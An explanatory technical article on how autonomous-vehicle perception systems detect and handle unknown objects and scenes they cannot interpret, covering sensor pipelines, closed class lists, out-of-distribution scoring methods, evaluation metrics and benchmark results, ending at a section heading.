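# How autonomous vehicles handle unknown objects and scenes they cannot interpret

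## What the vehicle perceives and what can go unrecognised

An autonomous vehicle's software must work out from sensor data what surrounds the vehicle. It does this mostly with neural networks, which engineers train on recordings of traffic that people have labelled. These recordings contain many cars and pedestrians but few or no examples of lost cargo, stray animals or a motorway that police are closing lane by lane. The vehicle must still act safely when its software cannot identify a nearby object or interpret a scene.

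*Detecting and avoiding a ladder in the road*, a video page from the self-driving truck company Aurora, shows the company's system detecting a ladder in a motorway lane from more than 150 metres away and steering around it. At 65 mph, a truck covers that distance in about five seconds. A single company video of a success doesn't show how often the system misses a ladder. The ladder is still a useful example to follow through the software, because each stage between the sensors and the brakes can fail to account for it in a different way.

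### From the sensors to the planner

An autonomous vehicle's sensors produce measurements, which software then uses to identify objects. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the equipment on the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A lidar unit on the roof timed the return of laser pulses to measure distances in every direction, out to a little over 100 metres. Eight radars reached 180 metres in a narrow 20-degree beam and 65 metres in a wider one. Eleven cameras supplied images, which the software used to detect and classify obstacles and to read signs and traffic lights. Before the software interprets this data, an object such as a ladder is a few laser returns, perhaps a weak radar echo, and a patch of pixels.

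Detection turns those measurements into candidate objects, each with a position and a size. Classification gives each one a name and a score, and in many systems the same network does both. In the system described by Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, each entry in the object list contains the object's class, height, width and distance from the vehicle, the time of sensing and a confidence level.

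Tracking then links detections over time, so that each object keeps one identity and the system can estimate its velocity. Prediction adds the paths the object might take, with a probability for each. The planner uses the result to choose the vehicle's own path and speed. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) call this result a world model in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, and note that it typically contains a list of nearby road users and other movable objects.

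The planner can receive more than a list of detected objects. *Perception component design*, from the documentation of the open-source driving system Autoware, describes perception as also passing on raw points from obstacles, a grid marking free space and blind spots, and the state of the traffic lights. The obstacle points are cruder than detected objects, but they might include points from a ladder that is missing from the object list.

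In the Uber crash, the sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the later stages of processing wasted that time because they could not label her correctly. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, radar detected her roughly six seconds before the impact, and lidar soon after. For the next five seconds, her label alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, because the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane in the car's direction when it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle, and treated her as static when it labelled her unknown. Each change of label also started a new track and discarded her earlier movement.

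### A class list with no ladder on it

A detector trained on labelled data can identify objects only as one of the classes it was trained on, called its known classes, and driving datasets have few classes. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) reports that driving datasets for object detection have at most 23 classes, while Open Images, a general image collection, has up to 600.

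The list of 23 classes comes from *nuScenes* (2020), a dataset recorded in the United States and Singapore. For the detection challenge, the organisers merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 labelled boxes, which left ten. They put debris, the class that would best fit a ladder, into a category called "void", along with animals, wheelchairs and strollers. None of these came near the cut-off. The *data card nuScenes* lists 3,016 boxes of debris, 0.26% of the total, and 787 of animals. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, ranks entries in its *2D Detection* challenge on only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. A company may well train its own vehicles on a longer private list, which may include "ladder", but that list will still leave some objects out.

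A typical detector with a fixed list of classes proposes regions of the image or lidar data that might contain an object, then scores each region against the known classes and against "background", meaning nothing of interest. Suppose a ladder is in the road and "ladder" is not one of the classes. If the detector proposes no region there, it misses the ladder. If it proposes a region but background scores highest, the software discards the region. If a known class scores highest, the ladder is added to the vehicle's object list under the wrong class.

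Some wrong labels are fairly harmless. If the software labels the ladder a barrier, the truck will avoid it much as it should. But if the software labels it a motorcycle, and prediction depends on labels as heavily as it did in Uber's system, the planner may receive a forecast that the ladder will move away down the lane.

These errors can be impossible to tell apart from outside the vehicle. Entrepreneur reported in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, citing the New York Times, that at least two Waymo cars drove over exploding fireworks in San Francisco on the Fourth of July in 2026. The software might have missed the fireworks, discarded them as background or classed them as litter that a car can safely drive over.

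Perception models often give a wrong name a high score. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, trace this to the closed list of names and the lack of an explicit mechanism for identifying unknown inputs. The usual scoring function, softmax, divides a fixed total among the listed names, so a high share for "barrier" means only that the other names fitted worse. A high score on a wrong or missing perception is false confidence, which is more dangerous than a low score because it does not prompt later parts of the system to react.

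Some software can label an object as unknown. ROS's *ObjectClassification*, the message format in which Autoware's detectors report a class and its probability, includes UNKNOWN alongside vehicles and pedestrians. It also has HAZARD, for an object that can endanger automated driving, and OVER_DRIVABLE, for something like a leaf. But a network trained on ten classes will not produce an eleventh by itself, even if the message format allows it. Autoware therefore includes a step that groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and gives each a shape without a label.

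### Unknown, rare, hidden or misread

The ladder is an unknown object, meaning a physical thing that belongs to none of the known classes. Researchers also call it out-of-distribution (OOD), or unlike the model's training data, and they use that term for whole images and scenes too. Three other situations can cause the same swerve or collision, and it is useful to distinguish them because the remedies differ.

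A model may fail to detect a rare example of a known class, even though its list of labels includes the correct one. Shoeb and colleagues call such a case an anomaly, giving an atypical type of vehicle as their example, and reserve OOD for categories wholly absent from training, though they acknowledge that the literature has no universally accepted definition of OOD. The organisers of *nuScenes* tested early detectors on the dataset and measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects present and reports fewer that aren't there. A lidar detector called PointPillars scored 68.4 on cars but 4.1 on construction vehicles, which are scarce in the data and vary a great deal in size and shape. It scored 1.1 on bicycles, only partly because they were rare. That score rose to 30 when the organisers counted only bicycles on roads and pavements,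 probably because the others tended to be parked and half hidden. These are 2020 baselines, so the gap between classes is more instructive than the scores themselves.

A vehicle's sensors cannot see the pavement behind a parked van or the lane beyond a bend, so the classifier has no data from those areas. Treating "no object detected" as "no object there" would be a mistake. Autoware keeps a separate grid for such blind spots because a moving object can suddenly emerge from one.

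In the remaining case, called a semantic anomaly, the software recognises every object but misses what they mean together. For example, it may recognise cones, workers and parked trucks but not that their arrangement means the road is closed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026, after three of them entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were creating a traffic break, a manoeuvre to slow the traffic behind them. Software can easily recognise a police car as a vehicle, but it must also interpret the car's movement as an instruction not to pass. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes what the cars did but not what their software had detected, so some of these incidents may also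 have involved detection failures.

Whether something counts as unknown also depends on the part of the vehicle in question. Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a traffic-sign model whose training data contained no pedestrians. Pedestrians are unknown to that model, but not to a vehicle that carries a second model for detecting them. They also describe the reverse, in which the lidar correctly detects a pedestrian but the vehicle ignores the detection because its software ranks the cameras above the lidar.

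### Scene interpretability

All four situations make the system's overall account of its surroundings less reliable. Scene interpretability is the extent to which the driving system can form a reliable account of the whole scene. It depends on both the system and the scene, since a vehicle with good radar may be able to interpret a foggy junction that a vehicle with only cameras cannot.

The term is easily confused with explainability, which is how well a human can understand why a model produced a given output. An engineer could trace exactly which pixels led a network to label the ladder a barrier, but that would not make the vehicle's interpretation of the scene more accurate. A network can also interpret an empty road in sunshine correctly even if nobody understands how it works.

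Scene interpretability appears to have no standard metric or agreed definition, but several measurements stand in for it. Some estimate how far the cameras can see through fog or rain, or how much of the road ahead is hidden. Others compare the current image with the training data, check whether separate perception systems agree, or predict how large the driving model's next error will be. Any of these can serve as a scene score if the vehicle computes it while driving, but each measures only part of interpretability. For example, the cameras may have perfect visibility at the entrance to a construction closure that the software is about to misread.

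A cruder safeguard is to restrict where and when the vehicle drives. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which its makers designed it, and US policy since 2016 has held that the definition should cover speed range, roadways, geographic area and environmental conditions. According to the NTSB, Uber limited its test vehicles in Tempe to 45 mph on premapped urban and rural roads and ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow, but did not restrict lighting conditions. The software would not engage off the mapped route, but the human operator was responsible for following the weather limits. A vehicle within its ODD may still meet a scene it cannot interpret, such as a ladder on a dry, mapped road at noon, because almost any ODD includes those road conditions.

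A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks during driving whether another component's output can be trusted. Aslam and colleagues distinguish two designs. A situation monitor checks whether the current situation resembles those that the developers considered. A function monitor checks the perception output itself. Theirs compares the objects detected by a camera network and a lidar network within a zone around the vehicle, whose size depends on factors including speed and steering. If the two lists disagree by more than a set threshold, the monitor can trigger a fallback, which may end in a stable stop called the minimal risk condition. They tested the function monitor on a model car in a laboratory, using predefined scenarios and a qualitative evaluation, so the test is little more than a demonstration of the idea. The monitor also can't detect an error that both networks share.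 If neither network has learned about ladders, both may miss one, and the monitor would find no disagreement.

### Noisy data and missing training data

Hoss and colleagues divide perceptual uncertainty into uncertainty about an object's state (its velocity is estimated too low), its existence (the software misses it), and its class (a pedestrian is classified as a cyclist). The cause of the uncertainty matters just as much for a monitor, which needs to distinguish between two causes.

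Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noisy or incomplete data. At dusk, from 150 metres away, the ladder may cover so few pixels that they could equally show a shadow or a seam of tar. Training on more images of ladders would not help much, because this image lacks the detail needed to tell them apart. A better sensor would help, as would driving closer, which is safer at a lower speed.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. For example, a ladder may lie in full sun 20 metres ahead, with every rung sharp in the image, but the model has never been trained on ladders. Driving closer enlarges the image but still doesn't allow the model to identify the ladder. Training on labelled examples of ladders would fix this, but it can't be done during the trip.

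Real failures often combine the two. *nuScenes* reports that two camera-based detectors lost 55% and 58% of their average precision on night scenes, relative to the full validation set. Darkness is a plausible cause, but the lidar detector also lost 36%, even though lidar emits its own light. The paper notes that night scenes contain very few objects and that people find poorly visible objects harder to label, so part of the loss may come from the data and the scoring rather than the sensor.

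### Scoring a detector of unknown objects

A detector for unknown objects normally outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Suppose a test set has 10,020 patches of road, of which 20 contain an obstacle. These counts are invented:

| Threshold | Obstacles caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 10,000) | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
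|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 16 | 84 | 80% | 0.84% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 481 | 95% | 4.81% | 3.8% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 1,980 | 100% | 19.8% | 1% |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real obstacles that the detector catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that correspond to real obstacles.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random obstacle patch scores higher than a random clear one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.99, which seems close to perfect.

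AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Weighting each gain in recall by the precision at that point gives an AUPRC of about 0.30 for the same table. The false alarms barely affect AUROC because it divides them by 10,000 clear patches, whereas precision compares them with the handful of real obstacles. Shoeb and colleagues therefore prefer AUPRC for road images, where obstacle pixels are scarce.

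FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the true positives. Here it is 4.81%, which amounts to about 25 false alarms for every obstacle caught. Shoeb and colleagues regard it as the more safety-relevant measure because it fixes the share of obstacles caught and then measures the resulting false alarms.

The ranking of detection methods can change with the metric. In a comparison of 16 methods on a benchmark of lost objects on the road, the method listed as LR comes second on AUPRC, with 83.7%, but has the worst FPR95, at 100%. This means that a threshold low enough to detect 95% of obstacle pixels also flags every ordinary pixel. LR comes first, with 72.6%, on an average F1 score that counts whole objects and penalises both misses and false detections. Pixel-based metrics give more weight to large objects, so a ladder 150 metres away has little effect on the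 score because it covers few pixels.

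## Flagging objects that fit no known class

A network with no class for ladders can still produce a number, called an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, that tends to rise when a ladder comes into view. Most researchers compute it from semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class such as road or car. The scores then form a map of the image, ideally with high values on the ladder and low values elsewhere. Other methods score the boxes that a detector draws around objects. Boxes are closer to what a planner uses, but this approach misses the ladder if the detector draws no box around it.

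Researchers test most of the camera methods on two benchmarks. According to the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 327 test images, which contain 388 objects of 31 kinds in clear weather, at night and in snow. A version of LostAndFound filtered for this task has 1,043 images and 1,709 objects, but only seven kinds. In both, an object is "unknown" if it falls outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of European city streets on which most of these networks are trained.

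### Raw scores and softmax

For each pixel or box, a classifier's last layer outputs one raw score per known class, called a logit. Softmax converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose the known classes are barrier, car and motorcycle, and a ladder produces the logits (4, 1, 0). The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so "barrier" receives 54.6 out of 58.3, or about 94%. A real barrier might produce (10, 7, 6). Every exponential is about 400 times larger, so "barrier" again receives 94%. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so its output doesn't show that the ladder fitted every class worse than the real barrier did.

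Four simple scores use these outputs. In each case a higher value means that the object is more likely to be unknown:

| Score | Formula | Ladder (4, 1, 0) | Barrier (10, 7, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | $1 - \max_k p_k$ | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Maximum logit | $-\max_k z_k$ | −4 | −10 |
| Energy | $-\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | −4.07 | −10.07 |

Maximum softmax and entropy give the ladder and the barrier the same score, while maximum logit and energy give them different scores. Energy is close to the maximum logit when one class dominates, but it also takes the other classes' logits into account. Logits of (4, 4, 4) give an energy of −5.10, so an object that resembles three classes equally is scored as more familiar than one that resembles a single class just as strongly.

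This invented example favors the maximum logit and energy because it gives the unknown object small logits, which real networks don't always do. Softmax training rewards a network for the gap between the right class and the others, but doesn't require low scores for objects missing from the data, so measured results are mixed. With one network, Shoeb and colleagues obtained an AUPRC of 60.2% with the maximum logit and 36.9% with entropy on LostAndFound, but 42.7% with both on the obstacle track. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite of what the example suggests for objects that a lidar detector found in nuScenes. Maximum softmax had the best AUROC of the three scores compared, at 0.889, followed by the maximum logit at 0.859 and energy at 0.822.

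### Disagreement between networks

Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points, called an ensemble, and compare their outputs. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network, by running it several times and switching off a random selection of its units each time. The aim is to separate uncertainty that comes from a poor image (aleatoric) from uncertainty that comes from missing training data (epistemic). For $M$ networks with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and an average prediction $\bar{p}$, the entropy $H$ divides as follows:

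$$H(\bar{p}) = I + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

The sum on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, $I$, measures how much the networks' predictions differ and estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two networks must choose between "barrier" and "motorcycle". If both output 50% for each, the total entropy is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero, as expected for an ambiguous image. If one network outputs 90% and 10% while the other outputs the reverse, the average is still 50% for each and the total is still 1 bit. But each network's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, and the disagreement between them accounts for the other 0.53.

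The ensembles in the survey's comparison use the total, which mixes the two causes. On the obstacle track, they reached an AUPRC of 1.06% and dropout reached 4.88%, compared with 15.72% for maximum softmax from a single network. Using $I$ alone might help, but networks that share a class list and a training set can all give a ladder the same wrong label, and then $I$ is low as well.

### Training on pasted-in objects

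Outlier exposure gives a network examples of objects outside its class list. Engineers cut objects such as chairs or giraffes out of a general photo collection, often COCO, and paste them into street images. They then train the network to respond differently to the pasted pixels. Maximized Entropy trains it to spread probability evenly over the known classes on those pixels, while other methods train for low logits or add an extra class for unknown objects. Engineers hope the network learns what objects on a road have in common and can then flag one that was not in its training data, such as a ladder.

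This training can matter more than the choice of score. In the survey's own test, it raised the entropy score's AUPRC from 42.7% to 81.5% on the obstacle track and from 36.9% to 85.4% on LostAndFound. But it does not always work well, as PEBAL, which also trains on pasted objects, reached only 5.0% on the obstacle track.

Retraining also makes the network slightly worse at recognizing ordinary traffic. Shoeb and colleagues found that mean intersection over union, the average overlap between the predicted and true regions of the known classes, fell by 1.6 points with Maximized Entropy and by 2.5 points with RbA, a mask-based method. A vehicle meets far more cars and pedestrians than unknown objects such as ladders, so even a small loss could outweigh the gain in detecting those objects. Several later methods therefore leave the original network unchanged and train a small extra module to detect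 unknown objects.

### Regions that every class rejects

RbA, short for "rejected by all", builds on Mask2Former, a segmentation network that proposes whole regions instead of classifying pixels one at a time. Each proposed region, or mask, has a value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 at every pixel, which is high where the mask covers that pixel. Each mask also has a probability $p_i(k)$ for every known class $k$. Adding up the masks gives a pixel's support for each class, and RbA turns the support into a score:

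$$q_k = \sum_i p_i(k)\, m_i \qquad\qquad \text{RbA} = -\sum_k \tanh(q_k)$$

The tanh function keeps any one class from contributing more than 1. A clearly negative score means at least one class fits the pixel, and a score near zero means none does.

A mask labelled "road" with 97% probability might have a value of 0.98 at a pixel on the asphalt beside a ladder. The support for "road" is then 0.95, and the pixel's score is −0.74. The same mask might drop to 0.05 on one of the rungs. If no other mask covers that pixel, its score is −0.05. Softmax would still divide 100% among the known classes there, whereas RbA can give all of them low support.

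With outlier exposure, RbA has an AUPRC of 95.12% and an FPR95 of 0.08% on the obstacle track, compared with 15.72% and 16.60% for maximum softmax. Even without pasted objects, its AUPRC is 87.85% and its FPR95 is 3.33%. Part of this advantage may come from its large backbone of about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a vehicle.

On LostAndFound, RbA falls to 79.25% and 22.57%. The drop is surprising because LostAndFound matches Cityscapes in lighting, camera and location, while the obstacle track differs considerably from Cityscapes. Small objects are one possible cause. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* that mask-based methods can miss them. If the "road" mask covers a small piece of debris, the debris pixels get scores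 similar to those of asphalt, and a threshold low enough to catch them also flags a lot of real asphalt.

### Likelihood ratios

A simple way to find obstacles would be to model what free road looks like and flag anything improbable. Unfortunately, a model fitted to one dataset sometimes gives higher probabilities to images from a completely different one. A likelihood ratio avoids relying on that single model by comparing two explanations of the same features $x$, the numbers with which a network describes part of an image:

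$$\text{LR}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{obstacle}}(x)}{p_{\text{free}}(x)}$$

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false alarm rate misses fewer obstacles. But the lemma assumes that both distributions are known. Engineers can estimate $p_{\text{free}}$ from plenty of examples of free road, but nobody has samples of every possible obstacle, so they use a substitute collection for the other distribution.

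In *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to whole segments. They place a regular grid of points over the image and use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general network that outlines objects without naming them, to produce a segment around each point. SAM represents each segment as 2,048 numbers. They compare these numbers with those of 10,000 stored segments of free space and 10,000 of obstacles, and average the segment's similarity to the five closest in each collection. If the obstacle average is at least as high as the free-space average, they label the segment an obstacle.

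This method, listed as LR, has an FPR95 of 100% on LostAndFound despite its high AUPRC. The grid can miss a small object that lies between its points, and the method treats anything without its own segment as free road. It misses more than 5% of the obstacles this way, so no useful threshold can detect 95% of them.

Hölle and colleagues compute a ratio for each pixel. They train a small classifier to separate the features of street scenes from those of pasted objects, which yields the ratio without a model of either distribution. An ordinary classifier tends to be overconfident about features unlike anything in its training data. Theirs outputs an amount of evidence for each side and adds 1 to both:

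$$\text{LR} = \frac{e_{\text{unknown}} + 1}{e_{\text{known}} + 1}$$

Evidence of 19 against 1 gives a ratio of 10, while 0.19 against 0.01 gives only about 1.2, although dividing the raw amounts would give 19 in both cases. An object that resembles neither collection therefore gets a middling score. That score can still stand out from the score for asphalt, which has plenty of evidence for being known. On LostAndFound, this approach had an FPR95 of 1.20%, compared with 6.63% for an ordinary classifier of the same design.

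Hölle and colleagues also claim an average false positive rate of 2.5% over five datasets, the lowest of any leading method. The comparison is uneven because most of the other methods lack results on at least one dataset. They also report an average of 3.52% for a method called UNO, but the four rates they list for it average about 2.4%.

### Comparison with descriptions in words

CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, converts both into vectors so that a picture of a car lies close to the word "car". Two methods from 2026 use it to check whether an object matches the description of any known class. Neither needs the word "ladder" to flag a ladder as unknown, since a ladder should match none of the descriptions well.

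In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, He, Tang and colleagues (2026) use CLIP mainly to prevent false alarms on the sky and trees, which are known classes but vary widely in appearance. Their method, VL-Anomaly, trains Mask2Former's features to lie close to CLIP's descriptions of the known classes, first for pixels and then for whole masks. For each class $k$, it combines the network's own confidence, the similarity between the local features and the description, and the similarity between the whole image and the description:

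$$S = 1 - \max_k \left(0.7\, S_{\text{conf}}^{(k)} + 0.2\, S_{\text{text}}^{(k)} + 0.1\, S_{\text{img}}^{(k)}\right)$$

The network's confidence still has most of the weight. The whole-image term has the same value at every pixel, so it can't locate an object by itself.

VL-Anomaly helped most on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, which scores the whole image. Its FPR95 there was 3.5%, compared with 14.6% for Mask2Anomaly, an earlier mask-based method. On the obstacle track it did slightly worse than Mask2Anomaly, with an AUPRC of 91.0% against 93.3% and an FPR95 of 0.6% against 0.2%. This fits its purpose, since the obstacle track scores only the road, which has no sky or foliage to flag by mistake. VL-Anomaly also trains on pasted COCO objects, so its results don't show that descriptions can replace outlier exposure.

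ALOOD, the method of Kösel and colleagues, applies the idea to lidar. For each box from an existing detector, it combines the local lidar features, a summary of the scene, and the box's position, size and orientation. During training it learns to convert this information into a vector $v$ close to CLIP's version of a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian." During driving, the vehicle needs only the stored vectors $t_k$ for the known classes. The score is

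$$s = \lVert v \rVert \cdot \max_k \cos(v, t_k)$$

and a low score marks the object as unknown. The length of the vector, $\lVert v \rVert$, helps because it tends to be greater for known objects.

Kösel and colleagues tested ALOOD on the classes that nuScenes groups as "void", such as debris and animals. They reverse the usual meaning of FPR95 by setting the threshold to accept 95% of known objects and reporting the share of unknown objects that pass as known. ALOOD failed to flag 37.3% of the unknown objects, compared with 44.6% for maximum softmax. A rival method that trains on resized copies of known objects missed 37.0%, but this rose to 66.7% with a different version of the detector, while ALOOD's share rose only to 38.8%.

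Much of ALOOD's gain seems to come from the geometry of the boxes. Without that information, it classified 46.4% of unknown objects as known, slightly more than maximum softmax did.

### Pixel scores and object scores

The survey's results for the main camera methods are below, in percent. PixOOD compares image patches with examples of each known class and doesn't train on outliers. F1 is the average object-level score.

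| Method | Obstacle track: AUPRC | FPR95 | F1 | LostAndFound: AUPRC | FPR95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.06 | 77.20 | 1.28 | 2.89 | 82.03 | 2.68 |
| Dropout | 4.88 | 50.31 | 1.05 | 36.78 | 35.55 | 12.99 |
| Maximum softmax | 15.72 | 16.60 | 6.25 | 30.14 | 33.20 | 10.32 |
| Maximized Entropy | 85.07 | 0.75 | 48.51 | 77.90 | 9.70 | 49.92 |
| PixOOD | 88.90 | 0.30 | 50.82 | 85.07 | 4.46 | 44.41 |
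| LR (segments) | 92.00 | 0.20 | 78.40 | 83.70 | 100.00 | 72.60 |
| RbA with outliers | 95.12 | 0.08 | 57.44 | 79.25 | 22.57 | 59.31 |

On the obstacle track, RbA leads on pixel-level metrics, but LR scores far higher than RbA on object-level metrics. To see how this can happen, suppose an image contains a crate of 9,000 pixels and a distant ladder of 100. A detector that finds only the crate, with no false alarms, catches 98.9% of the obstacle pixels but only one of the two objects. Another detector finds both objects but also flags 20 patches of asphalt of 60 pixels each. Its pixel precision is still 88%, even though 20 of the 22 objects it reports are false alarms.

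The object-level score counts correct objects (TP), false objects (FP) and missed objects (FN):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

This gives 0.67 for the detector that missed the ladder and 0.17 for the one that flagged the specks. On the benchmarks, a region counts as correct only if it overlaps the real object enough, and the organisers average F1 over several overlap thresholds. LR benefits from this because SAM outlines whole objects. RbA flags pixels that fit no known class, which can break one obstacle into several pieces.

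The object-level result matters more than the pixel score for a planner that works from a list of objects. But object-level F1 counts missing a distant scrap of debris the same as missing a crate directly ahead.

### Objects that never receive a box

Box detectors have a more basic problem, which pixel benchmarks don't measure. They learn to ignore unlabelled objects because their training treats them as background. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026), a detector trained only on known classes found 142 of the 557 obstacles in the RoadObstacle test set, even when any class name counted as correct. VOS, which creates artificial outliers among the network's internal features, found 16. Neither a better softmax score nor ALOOD would recover the missed objects, because both need a box to score. The vehicle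 would have to detect them by some other means, such as their geometry.

Ilyas and colleagues instead trained a detector to draw boxes around unknown objects. ChatGPT gave them a list of 90 objects that would be unusual in a street, and they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint these into street photographs. The generator sometimes painted another car when they had asked for a penguin, so they used a second detector to check each object and correct its box. They then trained their own detector on 10,702 images, with one extra class for all unknown objects.

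Their detector found 474 of the 557 obstacles, with 471 false boxes. On LostAndFound it found 1,245 of 1,928, with 2,565 false boxes, or about two for every obstacle it found. In the OoDIS benchmark, the best version reached 57.6% average precision on RoadObstacle, compared with 48.5% for the strongest earlier method. However, detection of known classes got somewhat worse. In one version, average precision fell from 40.8% to 38.8% over all known classes and from 35.8% to 32.3% for bicycles.

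### Few obstacles and familiar outliers

High scores on these benchmarks reflect only a narrow range of hazards. LostAndFound has many objects but only seven categories, so a method can do well by handling a few kinds of debris. Both benchmarks count only obstacles on the road and assume that the vehicle already knows where the road is. They also discard predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, so a correct detection of a distant ladder and a scatter of small false alarms can both go uncounted. For the object-level scores, SegmentMeIfYouCan sets each method's threshold using the test labels, which a vehicle on the road doesn't have.

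Another doubt about outlier exposure is that the training objects may resemble the test objects. Shoeb and colleagues question whether objects are still unknown if the network has trained on examples of them. This doubt applies even more to LR, because its stored obstacles are real ones that a test vehicle recorded on city streets and highways, rather than pasted objects. Its results therefore suggest what a company could achieve with a good collection of road debris, but are weaker evidence about objects unlike any in that collection.

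Ilyas and colleagues tested the effect of overlap between training and test objects. Of their 90 kinds of training object, 20 also appeared in the test sets. Removing those 20 from the training images lowered one detector's average precision on RoadObstacle from 48.7% to 47.2%, while removing 20 kinds that did not appear in the tests lowered it to 48.3%. For another detector on LostAndFound, the score fell from 29.2% to 25.6% without the overlapping kinds and to 25.1% without 20 non-overlapping kinds. The variety of the training objects thus seems to matter about as much as their match with the test objects. This eases the concern about overlap for their method, but not for methods that use other collections of outliers.

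### Changes of country, camera and light

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, by Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, introduces ISSU, a harder test built from images of crowded Indian roads. ISSU has 3,436 training, 762 validation and 980 test images from the same source, plus 1,140 labelled test frames from consumer dashcam clips. The unknown objects include tyres, animals, water tanks, ropes, piles of stones and deep potholes, on the road or within two metres of it. The labels also cover the 19 known classes, so researchers can use the same images to check whether a method still recognises ordinary traffic.

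This design makes it possible to change the country and the camera separately. The table gives AUPRC followed by FPR95, in percent, on road surfaces only:

| Training images | Test images | RbA with outliers | PixOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | India, similar cameras | 95.8 / 1.7 | 93.1 / 4.3 |
| India | India, dashcam | 57.2 / 33.7 | 83.1 / 10.1 |
| Europe | India, better cameras | 76.1 / 68.9 | 92.3 / 5.1 |
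| Europe | India, dashcam | 37.9 / 87.9 | 84.3 / 10.8 |

RbA is slightly better than PixOOD when the training and test images match, and much worse in the other rows. PixOOD's advantage is limited to the road. Over the whole image, with matching training data, its AUPRC was 20.3%, compared with 79.1% for RbA, because methods that score single pixels flagged many random spots off the road.

RbA's FPR95 rose from 3.4% on clear daytime images to 74.4% on images with darkness, rain or fog, while its AUPRC over the whole image fell only from 79.6% to 75.4%. Most obstacle pixels were still easy to separate in the poor conditions, but catching the hardest few per cent meant flagging most of the scene. RbA also did much worse on small objects, with an object-level F1 of 11.9% for the smallest group and 71.4% for large objects.

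So many false alarms would also impair the rest of the vehicle's perception. Laskar and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and true regions of known classes, counting any pixel wrongly flagged as unknown as an error. With a threshold that caught 95% of unknown pixels, RbA's overlap fell from 72.9% to 67.8% when the training and test images matched. When RbA had instead trained on European streets, it fell from 57.5% to 11.9%.

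### Flicker between video frames

A camera on a moving vehicle captures the same obstacle in many consecutive frames, but most of these methods process each frame separately. A method can therefore detect an obstacle in one frame, miss it in the next and then detect it again with a different shape. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) measures this with video consistency, which is the share of the pixels covered by an obstacle in every frame of a short sequence that the method also marks in every frame.

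A method could score perfectly by marking the whole image as an obstacle. Rai and colleagues therefore calculate the same share for the background and combine the two with a harmonic mean:

$$VC^{*} = \frac{2 \cdot VC_{\text{obstacle}} \cdot VC_{\text{background}}}{VC_{\text{obstacle}} + VC_{\text{background}}}$$

Marking everything gives 100% for the obstacle and zero for the background, so $VC^{*}$ is zero.

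On LostAndFound sequences, maximum softmax scored 22.8%, RbA 36.5% and the maximum logit 52.1%. Rai and colleagues also tested four networks designed for video. Three scored between 25.2% and 35.1%, below the maximum logit applied to single images. The fourth, a version of SAM 2 that they adapted to the task, scored 54.2% and had the lowest FPR95 in the comparison, at 6.2%, but its object-level F1 was 14.7%, compared with 44.3% for the maximum logit.

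The energy score had a $VC^{*}$ of zero, even though it nearly equals the maximum logit when one class dominates. Video consistency compares masks, which are made by applying a threshold to the scores, so the threshold may explain much of the gap between these two methods and some of the other differences.

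## Detecting obstacles without naming them

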